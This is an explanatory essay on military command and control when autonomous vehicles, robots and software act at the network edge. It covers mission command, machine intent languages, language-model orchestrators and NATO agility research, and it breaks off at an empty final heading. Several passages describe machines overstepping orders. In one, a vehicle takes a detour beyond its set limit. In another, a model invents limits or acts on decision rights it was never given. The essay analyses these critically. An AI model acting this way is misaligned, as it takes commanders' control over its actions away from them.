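# Command and control when the units at the network edge are autonomous vehicles, robots or software

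## What are command, control and the edge of a military network?

Command and control (C2) is the exercise of authority and direction by a commander over assigned forces to accomplish a mission. This is close to the official American definition in the U.S. Army manual *ADP 6-0* (2019), and allied forces use similar wording. C2 includes the orders, the staff officers who draft them, the radios that carry them and the reports that come back. For nearly all of its history, it has meant people directing other people. Armed forces now also direct uncrewed aircraft, ground robots and computer programs that choose some of their own actions, and it is not obvious how much of a system designed for people will work for them.

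### Command as distinct from control

Official definitions barely distinguish command from control. In *Power to the Edge*, a book from the Pentagon's C2 research programme, Alberts and Hayes (2003) note that the American definition of "command" already includes "controlling". Some earlier writers had called command an art and control a science, while others assigned command to the commander and control to the staff. Alberts and Hayes also report a sharper distinction from Ross Pigeau and Carol McCann, who define command as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission". For Pigeau and McCann, control is the set of structures and processes that command devises to enable itself and manage risk, and each of these structures takes away some flexibility.

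*Understanding Command and Control* (2006), a later book by Alberts and Hayes, explains the distinction more simply with a thermostat. The person who chooses the target temperature exercises command. The device exercises control by comparing that target with the room temperature and switching the heater on or off. The example then changes so that the people in the room can adjust the heating, fans and windows themselves. This decentralises control, but the occupants can now work against each other, such as when one opens a window while another turns up the heat. Command therefore takes more work, because the occupants have to settle on a temperature by delegating, negotiating or collaborating.

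In a military operation, command establishes the intent, including how much risk is acceptable. It also assigns roles, provides resources and sets rules and constraints, such as rules of engagement, which state when a unit may use force. Alberts and Hayes call the result the initial conditions. Control then involves monitoring events and making adjustments as they unfold. They think control should aim to keep the situation within bounds, for instance to take a hill by nightfall without exceeding a tolerable number of casualties. This is more realistic than aiming for the best possible outcome, because nobody can predict a battle well enough to find it. The two functions overlap slightly, because an adjustment may change the intent itself.

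Part of command is assigning decision rights, which are the authority to make a given kind of choice without asking a superior. A patrol leader may have the right to pick a route but not to call in artillery. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a spectrum from systems that concentrate these rights in one person or a few to systems that spread them evenly, with nearly every real force in between.

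*Understanding Command and Control*, by Alberts and Hayes, warns against judging C2 by mission success alone. Defining the mission is part of command, so a commander who sets too easy a mission will look good, and a force with poor C2 can still win when the enemy is weak or its own equipment is excellent. Alberts and Hayes would measure how well the people in charge performed the functions of C2, with the outcome as only one factor. The warning also applies to machines, since a swarm can find its target even when nobody is directing it well.

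### Mission command and command by negation

Mission command is a philosophy in which superiors state purpose and limits, and subordinates choose how to act. The U.S. Army traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. Reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, and later Helmuth von Moltke, had to work out how to command large armies over battlefields too wide for one headquarters to follow. The officer on the spot often knew more than the general staff, and could take an opportunity that would have passed before an order arrived. After decades of argument, and wars against Denmark, Austria and France, the German Drill Regulation of 1888 codified the practice, called *Auftragstaktik* ("mission-type tactics") in German. The superior supplies a goal, the resources and a time frame. The subordinate plans the rest, and may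 go against earlier instructions if the situation demands it and the action still serves the superior's intent.

American regulations of 1905 had a similar rule that an order should contain everything beyond the subordinate's own authority and nothing more. Part of the reason was delay. If an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way, the writer should leave out detailed instructions, stress the objective and leave the means open.

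Mission command relies on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and desired end state. An officer ordered to seize a bridge can't carry out that order if she finds the bridge destroyed. If she also knows that the purpose was to get a division across the river by morning, she can look for a ford. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues summarise, treats mission command as impossible without such a statement. It also calls for competent subordinates and trust in both directions. Hepworth and colleagues cite a finding by Sjøgren and Nilsson that Western militaries which all claim the philosophy differ considerably in how they apply it, perhaps because competence and trust take years to build. The U.S. Army confused its own terms for a while by using "mission command" for a philosophy, a system and a category of military tasks. Its 2019 manual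 brought back "command and control" as the general name.

Command by negation, used in the U.S. Navy, is closely related. A ship's captain announces what he is about to do, marks the message UNODIR ("unless otherwise directed"), and does it. The superior steps in only to object. The navy adopted this practice in the 1980s, when radar aircraft, undersea listening systems and satellites began to deliver more information than one officer coordinating a whole task force could absorb. Better communications also let captains act independently while keeping the senior officer informed. But a superior who receives a steady flow of reports is tempted to meddle, and a captain who sees only part of a crisis may escalate it with a tactically sound move.

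Under mission command the superior consents in advance by stating their intent, whereas under command by negation the superior consents by staying silent. Silence means consent only if the report arrived and somebody had time to read it. That is usually a fair assumption between a captain and an admiral, but not when the radio link is jammed or when a machine acts within a tenth of a second of announcing its plan.

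### The argument of *Power to the Edge*

Alberts and Hayes wrote their 2003 book at the request of John Stenbit, the assistant secretary of defense responsible for the Pentagon's networks. Alberts directed research and strategic planning in Stenbit's office. They use "the edge" to mean the place where an organisation interacts with and affects its operating environment. In a traditional hierarchy, the people at the edge are closest to events but have the least power to respond to them.

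Alberts and Hayes explain this by how hard it used to be to share information. Industrial-age armies divided war into specialised tasks that somebody had to coordinate. One superior can direct only a handful of subordinates, so large forces developed many layers of middle managers. Each layer that a report passed through added delay and a chance of distortion. The telephone did not remove the problem, because a caller still had to recognise that a fact mattered, know who needed it, and reach that person while they were near a phone. On a modern network, a unit can post what it knows with a label describing it, and anyone who needs the information can retrieve it, so the unit doesn't have to guess beforehand who that will be. When sharing is this easy, much of the middle management loses its function.

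That is a case for moving information, and their example of a corporal at a roadblock best shows the case for moving decision rights as well. It is night, and a car is approaching fast with no sign of stopping. If the occupants are civilians, shooting may kill them and lose the local population's trust. If they are attackers, holding fire may get soldiers in the corporal's unit killed. The corporal has no time to ask anyone and must rely on orders, rules of engagement, some knowledge of recent incidents and common sense. More information would help, but only because the corporal also has the right to act on it.

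Alberts and Hayes propose self-synchronisation, in which units use shared information and shared intent to coordinate without orders from above. This is their reply to the usual objection that a force run this way would fall into chaos. Self-synchronisation requires a clear and consistent understanding of the intent; good information and a shared awareness of the situation; competence at all levels of the force; and trust in the information, equipment, superiors, subordinates and peers. They do not recommend it where these are missing, and they would keep central control for crises in which a misstep could start a war.

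Alberts and Hayes use the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805 as their main historical case. Admiral Nelson planned to sail straight at the French and Spanish line and break it, so that the battle would become a set of ship-to-ship fights in which his better-trained crews had the advantage. He discussed the plan with his captains in meetings aboard his flagship. Once the shooting began, the captains could hardly communicate, yet several times one British ship joined another against a larger opponent, attacking from the opposite side. The British lost no ships, while Alberts and Hayes count some 20 lost by the French and Spanish. Trafalgar is only one battle, picked because it went well. It is also a slightly awkward example for a book about networks, because the captains had done most of their sharing beforehand, in conversation, which makes the battle better evidence for shared intent and competence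 than for bandwidth.

The experimental support is even thinner. Alberts and Hayes describe work by Harold Leavitt and Homa Bahrami, who gave small groups a puzzle in which each member held a necessary piece of information. Some groups could communicate only through a hierarchy, others only around a circle. The hierarchy was faster, but the circle learned faster and had better morale, and its members took the lead at different times. These results seem to imply that an organisation must choose between speed and adaptability. Alberts and Hayes think a fully connected network avoids this choice by giving everyone a central position, but they infer this from the technology, and the experiment did not test it.

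The edge that Alberts and Hayes wanted to empower consisted of people. Their book also mentions "edge devices", predicts that packs and swarms of small, cheap components will replace large platforms, and describes autonomous software agents that fetch and filter information for their users. But the corporal receives the decision rights, while the software spares him routine chores. The listed conditions for self-synchronisation include people's trust in their equipment, but not the equipment's understanding of the intent.

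### Machines as edge nodes

An edge node is a single unit at the edge of the network that can receive information, decide and act. Autonomous vehicles, robots and software can now be edge nodes, and they differ in what they sense, what they decide and what they can damage.

| Machine | Senses | Decides | Can damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed vehicle (in the air or at sea) | Wide areas at a distance, by camera, radar and radio receiver | Route and speed, where to point a sensor, when to turn back for fuel | Whatever it collides with or falls on, and whatever its weapon hits if it has one |
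| Ground robot | Close and cluttered surroundings, by camera, laser rangefinder and contact with the ground | A path round obstacles, whether a slope is passable, whether to stop for a person | People and objects within reach, its own cargo, traffic on a road it blocks, and any target of a weapon it carries |
| Software module | Data only: messages, sensor feeds, databases | Which report matters, which unit gets which task, which program to run next | Records and networks directly; people and equipment through every unit that acts on its output |

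Vehicles and robots also contain software, but a software module here means a program that sends its output to others rather than steering a single body. Unlike a vehicle or robot, it has no position on the map. One copy can feed many units, so a single mistake may reach all of them at once. It can also do harm without deciding anything. Hepworth and colleagues give the example of a program that merges sensor data into one picture for commanders. It recommends no course of action, but it influences what they think and therefore what they choose.

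Machines of the same kind can differ in how much they do by themselves. Under remote control, a person makes each choice and the machine carries it out, which requires a constant working link. Under supervised autonomy, the machine chooses and acts while a person watches and can stop it. Under autonomy within set limits, a person fixes the area, duration and permitted actions beforehand, and the machine acts within them whether or not anyone is watching. These labels describe functions more than whole machines, because an aircraft may fly itself while an operator controls its camera. The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, defines an autonomous weapon by one function: whether the system "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition therefore excludes an unarmed aircraft that flies itself for ten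 hours.

### A search at sea

In an invented example, a naval officer must search a 60-by-40-kilometre stretch of sea before dark. A small vessel that she suspects of laying mines is somewhere in the area, among fishing boats. She has six uncrewed aircraft with radar and cameras but no weapons, and a planning program on her ship's computer. The program is an orchestrator, software that turns a task set by a person into assignments for several machines. It divides the area into six strips, each 10 kilometres wide and 40 long, and sends one aircraft down each.

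Her intent has the usual parts. The purpose is to let a convoy pass safely at dawn. The method is to sweep with radar first and look closely only at vessels that behave oddly. The end state is that the suspect boat has been found and is being watched. She adds two limits. No aircraft may cross the eastern boundary, where another country's waters begin, and each must turn back with enough fuel to land. By setting these initial conditions, she has done most of the work of command.

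An hour later, one aircraft turns back with engine trouble, leaving part of its strip unsearched. Dealing with the gap is control. Under remote control, the officer tells the pilots of the neighbouring aircraft to cover it. Under supervised autonomy, the program redraws the strips and the officer has perhaps thirty seconds to object, which is command by negation with a machine in the captain's place. Under autonomy within set limits, the machines cover the gap and she finds out afterwards, which, from the outside, looks like mission command.

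Then a second aircraft detects the suspect boat moving fast towards the eastern boundary. The aircraft should follow the boat to serve the purpose of the mission, but must turn away to stay within its limit. A human pilot would recognise this conflict, and would know that crossing the boundary could start a diplomatic incident and that he would have to explain his decision. The aircraft has only a stored boundary line and a search task to act on.

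Some parts of C2 do not need a human subordinate. A thermostat can compare a reading with a target, and an aircraft can receive a role, a boundary and a fuel reserve as data. Alberts and Hayes also count inspiring and motivating people among the functions of C2, but that function does not apply when the subordinates are six aircraft. Under *Auftragstaktik*, Prussian commanders assumed that an officer understood what his superior was trying to achieve, had earned some trust, and could answer for what he did. The harder question is which of these C2 depends on, and which a commander can replace with something else when the subordinate is a machine.

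## Can a machine be given a mission instead of instructions?

The U.S. Army divides mission command into seven principles, which an article in the defence journal War on the Rocks lists as competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission-type orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. In 2020 Robert Bunker, an adjunct professor at the Army War College's Strategic Studies Institute, assessed whether each principle could apply to an armed robot. His publisher, the Association of the United States Army (AUSA), quotes him in its notice of the paper: "No military theorists imagined armed robot systems."

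Hepworth and colleagues reprinted Bunker's seven verdicts in 2026 and changed four of them. Mladen Viher (2020) explains the reasons for the original verdicts in a review of Bunker's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*.

| Principle | Bunker | Bunker's reason, as Viher gives it | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | Trust is an emotion that grows out of shared experience | No |
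| Shared understanding | Yes and no | A machine can follow the logic of a situation but not its moral side | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | Works only where the problem has a clear mathematical definition | Yes |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Same reason | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Same reason | Yes, if "functionally bounded" |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can calculate possible outcomes | Yes |
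| Competence | Yes | An algorithm can perform a task successfully | Not reassessed |

### Trust, understanding and competence

Mutual trust gets the only flat "No", and Hepworth and colleagues do not revise it. A commander can gain confidence in a machine by watching it work, but the machine has no confidence in the commander. The research they review suggests that people's trust in a robot depends mostly on its performance and attributes, and less on the person or the surroundings. This trust can also rest on a mistake. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that keeps following the platoon sergeant because its software gives too much weight to familiar data. The soldiers could easily mistake this for attachment and start treating the vehicle like the platoon's dog.

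Bunker is right that trust between a commander and a machine can't be mutual, but the loss is smaller than the word "No" suggests. A lieutenant who trusts her colonel will take a sensible gamble because she expects him to back her if it fails. A machine has no career to protect, so it doesn't need that assurance. But the lieutenant's knowledge of her colonel also lets her query an order that doesn't sound like him, and a machine can't do that unless somebody builds in an equivalent check.

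On shared understanding, Bunker separates logic from morality. If a human pilot searching for a minelayer flew over a capsized fishing boat, the pilot would report the people in the water without being ordered to. An autonomous aircraft would report them only if its designers had thought of the case. Hepworth and colleagues raise the verdict to "Yes", arguing that a machine can hold a working model of the mission, its objectives and its limits. That may be enough for many tasks. But later in the same work they point out that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, mostly with questionnaires, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined". A "Yes" seems hard to justify when nobody has defined what would count as meeting the principle.

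Bunker's "Yes" for competence needs the same qualification he attaches to intent and initiative. His evidence for what computers do well, as Viher relates it, comes from chess, go and poker, where the rules are fixed and complete. In modern combat he expects human inventiveness to prevail. A machine's competence therefore also depends on how well somebody has defined the problem, and "Yes and no" would have been the consistent verdict. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, ties competence to the assigned task. An officer who is good at searching the sea is usually tolerable at related jobs, while software that is excellent at searching may be unable to escort a ship.

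### Intent, orders and initiative

Hepworth and colleagues base most of their revision on an invented scenario in which a unit is under fire and one soldier is unconscious and needs surgery. Headquarters refuses to send a helicopter because there are anti-aircraft weapons nearby, so the commander decides to send the soldier to hospital in an autonomous ground vehicle. The vehicle's console offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one under trees, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander chooses the route under the trees and tells the vehicle aloud to put concealment before speed and to report at once if its exposure to detection rises above normal. If a detour adds more than 5% to the expected travel time, the vehicle must notify the commander and make a recommendation.

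On the way, dry ground throws up more dust than expected. The vehicle slows down to stay hidden, which adds 2–3% to the journey. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message that fails to get through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it. Hepworth and colleagues say one would expect the same of a human subordinate, and they cite it as disciplined initiative.

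The story shows what success would look like, but its ending is invented. The order is less clear than the paper suggests. It tells the vehicle to notify the commander above 5%, and the paper treats this as a limit on what the vehicle may do without approval. A soldier could ask which was meant, or would know from working with this commander. The order also doesn't say whether time lost to dust counts towards the 5%.

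More seriously, the vehicle broke a limit because doing so seemed to serve the commander's intent. Suppose the commander had set the 5% limit because friendly artillery was about to fire on the ground beyond it, and in the rush had not said so. The same software would have driven the casualty into the shelling. Disciplined initiative requires a subordinate to know which limits may bend, and human officers work this out partly by guessing why a limit exists. A machine can do it if somebody has labelled each limit in advance. The revised "Yes" is defensible on that condition, but accepting the condition means accepting most of Bunker's "no".

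### Calculating a risk and accepting it

Bunker and the revised assessment agree that machines can accept risk. Both give much the same reason, that a machine can calculate the likely outcomes and choose between them. The part about calculation is true. An aircraft's computer can estimate the chance of running out of fuel every second, and do it better than most pilots.

In the Australian doctrine that Hepworth and colleagues cite, accepting risk means that a commander weighs the risks of acting and of holding back, and manages them so that the force can act decisively. It also depends on trust, because how ambitious a subordinate is willing to be depends on how he thinks his commander will respond. In their own story, the console gives the odds of detection and breakdown for each route, and the commander picks one. The commander has accepted the risk on the soldier's behalf and will have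 to explain the choice if the soldier dies.

To compare a faster road with a safer one, a program also needs a figure for how many minutes of delay are worth one percentage point of safety. It can't work this out from the terrain data. The figure comes from a person, either typed in before the mission or set as a default by an engineer years earlier. A machine can then keep within the risk that someone has accepted, and can do so more consistently than a tired lieutenant. But if nobody has consciously chosen the figure, the machine will still act on one, and the force will be running a risk that no one has accepted.

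### Ways of writing intent down for a machine

Hepworth and colleagues say that moving from their story to practice would require encoding the machine's basic actions, its larger activities, its constraints and the commander's intent. Engineers can do this in several ways, which differ mainly in how much they leave for the machine to work out.

A predefined play is the most restrictive option. Designers write and test a routine such as "search this box" or "follow this contact", and the operator picks one and fills in a few blanks. People can easily predict and agree on what the play will do. The approach fails when the situation calls for a play that nobody has written. Hepworth and colleagues describe a proposal by Devitt that adapts this idea to responsibility for weapons. A commander would issue "advance control directives" that specify what a system may do in a range of scenarios, much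 as a patient leaves treatment instructions in case she can't speak.

Formal order languages, such as Battle Management Language and its successor C2SIM, break an order into fields for who must do what, where, when and why, so that one computer can send it to another without a person retyping it. Both were designed mainly for exercises in which a headquarters commands simulated units. The "who", "where" and "when" are easy to encode because they are names, coordinates and times. A "why" field can carry a purpose to the receiving machine, but the machine also needs a program that can use it.

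A commander can give a machine goals, constraints and priorities, and leave a planner to search for the best course of action that complies. This comes closest to mission command in form, and it also shows how vague ordinary military language is. In a hypothetical evacuation, a vehicle carrying a bleeding soldier is ordered to "prioritise concealment over speed". It can take a 40-minute route with a 10% chance of detection or a 60-minute route with a 9% chance. A planner that applies the priority strictly will choose the longer route, keeping the soldier on the road for another 20 minutes to cut the chance of detection by one percentage point.

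Most planners would instead minimise a weighted sum such as *d* + *w* × *t*, where *d* is the chance of detection in percentage points, *t* is the time in minutes, and *w* is the extra risk that the commander would accept to save one minute. With *w* at 0.2, the short route scores 10 + 8 = 18 and the long one 9 + 12 = 21, so the planner chooses the short route. If *w* were below 0.05, it would choose the long one. The commander did not specify *w* and would probably struggle to do so. In the story he does add that concealment comes first only "within the allowable mission time", which amounts to a limit on *t*. A limit of 50 minutes would rule out the long route whatever the weight. People find limits much easier to state than weights, which is a reason to express orders for machines as limits where possible.

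### JSwarm and its three verbs

Another approach is to design a small language that people can read and that matches the machine's workings exactly. *JSwarm* (Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet, 2022) borrows the structure of Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of Australia's Northern Territory with only three primary verbs: do, go and come. These verbs show whether something stays put, moves away or approaches, and other words supply the rest of the meaning. For instance, "he is looking at us" combines a root meaning "see" with the verb "do", because looking requires no movement.

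JSwarm's three verbs suit a swarm because many swarm programs set each machine's course by adding up its attractions to some things and its repulsions from others. "Come" stands for an attraction, "go" for a repulsion and "do" for staying in place. Abbass and his co-authors demonstrate JSwarm on sheep-herding, with an artificial sheepdog that must collect strays and drive the flock to a goal. The sentence `Dog1.Come((x=40,y=40).0.30).Collecting(NULL.0.20).Sheep5` means that the dog should reach a point within 30 seconds, starting now, and spend 20 seconds collecting sheep number five. Other sentence forms describe what an agent is doing now or what it is supposed to achieve.

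Abbass and his co-authors distinguish the level at which a machine communicates from the levels at which it reasons and controls its motors. They want every statement on one level to have an exact counterpart on the others, so that no meaning is lost between a sentence and the resulting movement. If that holds, checking the sentences also checks the behaviour. For example, a rule that rejects any sentence sending an aircraft across a boundary would also prevent the planner from ordering the crossing. The translation also has to be quick. In their example, the controller acts every second, the planner makes a new plan every five seconds and the machine reports every twenty. If composing a report took 25 seconds, each report would be further behind the action than the last.

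*JSwarm* assumes that the dog knows every sheep's position completely and accurately. No aircraft over a real sea will know the positions of the boats below that well. The demonstration is a written log of the dog announcing its own actions in a 100-by-100-metre paddock. No person gives the dog a command, and the paper leaves human trials for later. Hepworth and colleagues call JSwarm an initial bridge between doctrine and the computer representations that mission command needs, but Abbass co-wrote both works, so this is not an independent endorsement.

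A bigger difficulty is what JSwarm calls intent. An intent sentence such as `Dog1.Do.Herd.Herd1`, meaning that the dog must herd the flock, names an agent, an activity and an object. It has no place for a purpose, a limit or a desired end state, which are most of what an army means by intent, so an officer would call it a task. JSwarm can therefore deliver a mission order accurately once somebody has worked out what the order should be, but mission command leaves that work to the subordinate.

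### Language models as translators

Abbass and his co-authors kept their language small because they judged, in 2022, that artificial intelligence could not yet cope with ambiguity. Large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text, have since changed this. They accept an order in ordinary speech or writing and produce commands, code or a plan. In *LLM2Swarm* (2024), an "inform" prompt returned a readable summary of what a group of robots had been doing, and an "instruct" prompt turned a plain-language instruction into commands the robots could run. In the paper's showcase, the model correctly summarised the activity and interpreted an instruction to depart from the original task. *SwarmChat* (2025) presents a language-model interface for robot swarms that accepts more than one form of input.

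A demonstration can show that a machine is able to translate an order into a plan, but not how often the translation fails. *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) has a language model write code that plans a reconnaissance mission, divides the route among several drones and runs a checking program on board each one. Its distinctive measurement is how mission time changes with the number of drones. This helps in deciding how many to send, but a swarm can finish quickly even if it has misunderstood the request. To measure how faithfully the plans follow the orders, a researcher would need orders whose meaning experienced officers had agreed on beforehand. She would reword each order several ways and count how often the resulting plan dropped a limit, invented one or changed the priorities.

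In the search at sea, for example, a model told to "look closely only at vessels that behave oddly" might select every boat without an identification signal, which in some waters would be most of the fishing fleet. It might turn "stay clear of the boundary" into a five-kilometre margin that nobody ordered, and leave a strip of sea unsearched. Or it might treat a preference for radar as a ban on cameras. All of these plans would run without an error message. A formal language rejects a sentence it can't parse, so the operator has to rephrase it, but a language model nearly always turns an unclear order into a definite plan, and the operator may never learn that the order had another reading.

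Armies guard against misunderstanding with the back-brief, in which a subordinate repeats the mission and explains how he will carry it out. The vehicle in the evacuation story gives one before it sets off. But a language model that has misread an order can still write a fluent summary of what the commander wanted to hear, so the summary should come from the plan the machine will run. A restricted language like JSwarm could still be useful here. The model would translate speech into that language, the commander would approve the translation, and the machines would execute it exactly. The commander would then be checking the same order the machines follow, though she would need the time and patience to read it.

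### The search order, translated

The naval officer with six aircraft could state her intent in one sentence: "Find the boat that may be laying mines and keep it under watch, so that the convoy can pass safely at dawn." She would also give the method and the two limits described earlier. An orchestrator has to turn this into something like the following.

| The officer's words | What the program stores | What somebody had to add |
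|---|---|---|
| "Find the boat" | Six radar sweeps, one for each aircraft's strip | The height and speed that give good radar coverage |
| "Look closely only at vessels that behave oddly" | A camera pass over any vessel that meets a test | The test, such as stopping for ten minutes outside the fishing grounds |
| "Keep it under watch" | One aircraft within camera range, and a relief that arrives before it must leave | The range, and how sure a match must be |
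| "So that the convoy can pass safely" | A line of text attached to the mission | Nothing |
| "At dawn" | A time at which the watch ends | The hour |
| "Do not cross the boundary" | A line at which every aircraft turns back | A margin for wind and errors in position |
| "Keep enough fuel to land" | A reserve that grows with distance from the ship | An allowance for headwinds |

The program also needs stop conditions. The sweep ends when the officer confirms that a vessel is the suspect boat, or when the aircraft have covered all six strips without finding it. The watch ends at dawn or on her order. An aircraft abandons its current task when it reaches its fuel reserve or the margin at the boundary.

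This is a decent plan, and most of the right-hand column is detail that a staff officer would fill in without asking the commander. The weak point is the line about the convoy. The program stores the purpose of the whole mission, but none of its rules refer to that purpose.

Suppose a patrol ship saw the suspect boat at one o'clock with covered cargo on its deck, and at four an aircraft finds it heading home with the deck empty. The officer confirms the match, and the program starts the watch and calls back the other five aircraft because the suspect is in view. The mission is going well by every condition stored in the program. But the cargo may have been mines, which may now be in the water. At ten knots the boat could have travelled about 55 kilometres in those three hours, and part of its route may cross the convoy's path.

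A human subordinate would probably have noticed the missing cargo and thought of the convoy. He would have traced the boat's movements back through the radar record and warned the officer not to send ships that way until somebody had checked it. Her order didn't tell him to do this, but he could have inferred it from the purpose and from ordinary knowledge about why a minelayer would come home empty. A back-brief would not have exposed the gap either, because "find the boat and watch it" is what she asked for.

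Designers could add a rule about empty decks, then another rule after the next surprise. A language model offers a more general answer. It has been trained on a great deal of text about ships and mines, so if it receives the purpose along with the task, it may well infer what an empty deck means. This is a good argument for giving a machine the whole intent, even when it could run on a shorter order. The model could then report the empty deck to the officer and leave the decision to her. But if it sends five aircraft back along the boat's track by itself, it has reinterpreted her mission and used a decision right that she never gave it. Both responses start from the same inference, and the designers have to choose in advance which one the software may make.

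### The Pentagon's orchestrator competition

The U.S. military is paying companies to build this kind of translator. On 13 January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon's office for bringing in commercial technology, launched a prize challenge for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, with awards of up to $100 million in total. Its partners are the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which is part of U.S. Special Operations Command. *DIU, DAWG & Navy Launch $100M Prize Challenge for Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the software must take a commander's intent by voice, text or touch and turn it into coordinated action by many vehicles, while preserving human oversight. It should work with any make of vehicle, including those not designed to work together.

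Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the warfare group at the time, said that commanders should be able to direct machines in plain language, stating the effects they want along with constraints, timing and priorities. His list closely matches goals with constraints and priorities, but it omits purpose, unless "effects" covers it. DIU wants plain-language direction to replace menus and programming, and wants operators to keep a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why.

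The contest runs in rounds of increasing difficulty, and a company that fails to complete a round is eliminated. Companies work with military operators and test their software live, and the best performers can go straight to contracts for large-scale use. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead*, from November 2026, reports that evaluators weigh whether the software reduces the operator's workload and whether it can integrate a range of uncrewed systems. Both criteria matter to a force that owns many kinds of drone, but neither would catch an orchestrator that misreads its orders. The workload criterion could even reward one, since guessing at an unclear order interrupts the operator less than asking what she meant. The evaluators may well check for fidelity to orders too, but ExecutiveGov does not list it as a criterion.

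Little else about the contest is public. TechRadar's *Pentagon launches high-stakes AI drone swarm challenge* described it as a six-month competition and, citing Bloomberg, named SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI among the entrants. Google was among the companies chosen to advance but withdrew after an internal audit, according to Richman's *Google Suddenly Drops Its Bid To Build America's Drone Swarms* (2026). In November, ten months after the launch, the Department of War (the new name for the Department of Defense) said the effort was moving forward and that it would publish results once the competition ended.

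TechRadar doubts whether voice control will make command faster or add another layer between the operator and the machines. It also points out that drone light shows, often mistaken for swarming, follow preprogrammed routes under central control. Commanding a swarm by voice under electronic attack is far harder. Workload scores and a count of compatible vehicles would not settle whether voice control speeds up command. The department would also need to publish how often the machines did what the operator meant, including when her order left something out.

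## Which decisions should be made centrally and which at the edge?

Every decision a machine might make, from switching on a camera to entering another country's waters, involves some form of the choice between letting the search software act on an empty deck and having it report to the officer. C2 researchers had already spent years on the equivalent problem for human units, and they found the distinction between "centralised" and "decentralised" too crude.

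### Three dimensions of a C2 approach

A NATO research group called SAS-050 concluded that ways of doing C2 differ along three dimensions: who may decide what (the allocation of decision rights), who deals with whom and how freely (the pattern of interaction), and who gets to know what (the distribution of information). NATO's *C2 Agility*, the final report of a later group, SAS-085, treats these as the axes of a "C2 approach space". A strict hierarchy, where a few people decide and information moves along fixed channels, is in the opposite corner of this space from a loose network.

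The dimensions are logically separate but affect each other in practice. Suppose the naval officer's six aircraft are allowed to leave their strips to follow suspicious boats, but can't see what the others are doing. Two might follow the same boat and leave two strips unsearched. If instead every aircraft receives the full picture but has to ask permission before leaving its strip, much of that information goes unused. NATO warns of dysfunctional behaviour when an organisation restricts contacts and information without considering who holds the decision rights.

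A large force occupies more than one point in this space, because commanders give some subordinates more freedom than others with similar jobs and handle different tasks in different ways. The officer could likewise let a single machine choose its height but not its search area.

### From conflicted to edge C2

Another NATO group, SAS-065, identified five approaches along the diagonal from the closed corner of the space to the open one: conflicted, de-conflicted, coordinated, collaborative and edge C2. These approaches describe a collective, meaning several organisations that work on the same problem without a common superior, such as armies, police and aid agencies after an earthquake.

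Suppose an allied navy sends six aircraft to join the search. Under conflicted C2, the two navies share nothing and their aircraft may get in each other's way. Under de-conflicted C2, they exchange just enough to stay apart, perhaps by agreeing on a line that neither fleet crosses. Under coordinated C2, they also link some of their plans, so that the allied aircraft start with the waters the convoy will reach first. Under collaborative C2, they plan the whole search together. Under edge C2, everyone can see all the information and talk to anyone, and the best-placed aircraft from either navy goes after a contact.

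"Edge" has two meanings here. In *Power to the Edge*, Alberts and Hayes wanted superiors to pass decision rights down to the people in contact with events. On NATO's scale, each organisation passes decision rights to the collective. The allied navy could therefore move far towards edge C2 while its own pilots still steered every aircraft by remote control. Findings about the scale's five approaches are thus only indirect evidence about how much to delegate to a machine.

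### C2 agility and the SAS-085 studies

SAS-085 defined agility as the ability to bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances. Its central claim is that no single approach to C2 suits every situation. A force therefore has to notice when a change matters, work out which approach now fits, and switch to it in time.

Researchers can measure an approach's agility by trying it in every situation a force might face and calculating the share in which it succeeds. *Agility C2 Approach Autonomy* (Alberts and Conley, 2015) gives the example of a set of experiments that varied the noise in the information, the shared awareness the task required and the time allowed for a response. Three levels of each would give 27 situations. If edge C2 succeeded in 18 of them and a hierarchy in 9, edge C2 would be twice as agile. But if edge C2 failed in 4 of the 9 situations where the hierarchy succeeded,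 a force that could use either approach would succeed in 22.

SAS-085 tested twelve hypotheses. It ran experiments on four simulation platforms (ELICIT, IMAGE, WISE and PANOPEA), each with its own scenario and versions of the C2 approaches, and pooled the data in a meta-analysis. It also examined eight past events: the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, the cyber attacks on Estonia and Georgia, the earthquakes at Garda and in Haiti, the Munich and Vancouver Olympics, and operations in Helmand in 2010–11.

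NATO concluded that this evidence "substantially" validated the theory. No approach was right for every situation, and organisations that began with a suitable one were more likely to succeed. Alberts and Conley, summarising the wider research, add that the most networked approach is not always the best, and that circumstances can make the approach a force uses very different from the one it intended.

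The evidence is better for having several approaches than for switching between them. The experiments covered eight of the twelve hypotheses. SAS-085 relied on the case studies for the claims that being able to change approach makes a force more agile and that changing requires a force to monitor itself. Those studies were retrospective, and a researcher who knows how a disaster ended can more easily say which approach people should have switched to. The experiments did test whether a force with several approaches beats one that always uses the single most agile approach. But this is nearly true by arithmetic, as in the example with 22 situations, if the force always picks correctly and loses nothing by changing. Real forces do lose something, because people have to learn who is now in charge.

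SAS-085 also listed what future experiments should add, including mixtures of approaches within one collective and "more substantial network problems". A force of people and machines working over a jammed radio link would have both.

Practice has changed less than theory. In August 2026, NATO's Command and Control Centre of Excellence (C2COE) still described C2 as mainly hierarchical, divided by domain (land, sea, air and so on) and planned in sequence. SCSP's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024) proposes using artificial intelligence to combine coherent central direction with local adaptation, much the same combination the agility researchers wanted from networks.

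### Autonomy as a delegation of decision rights

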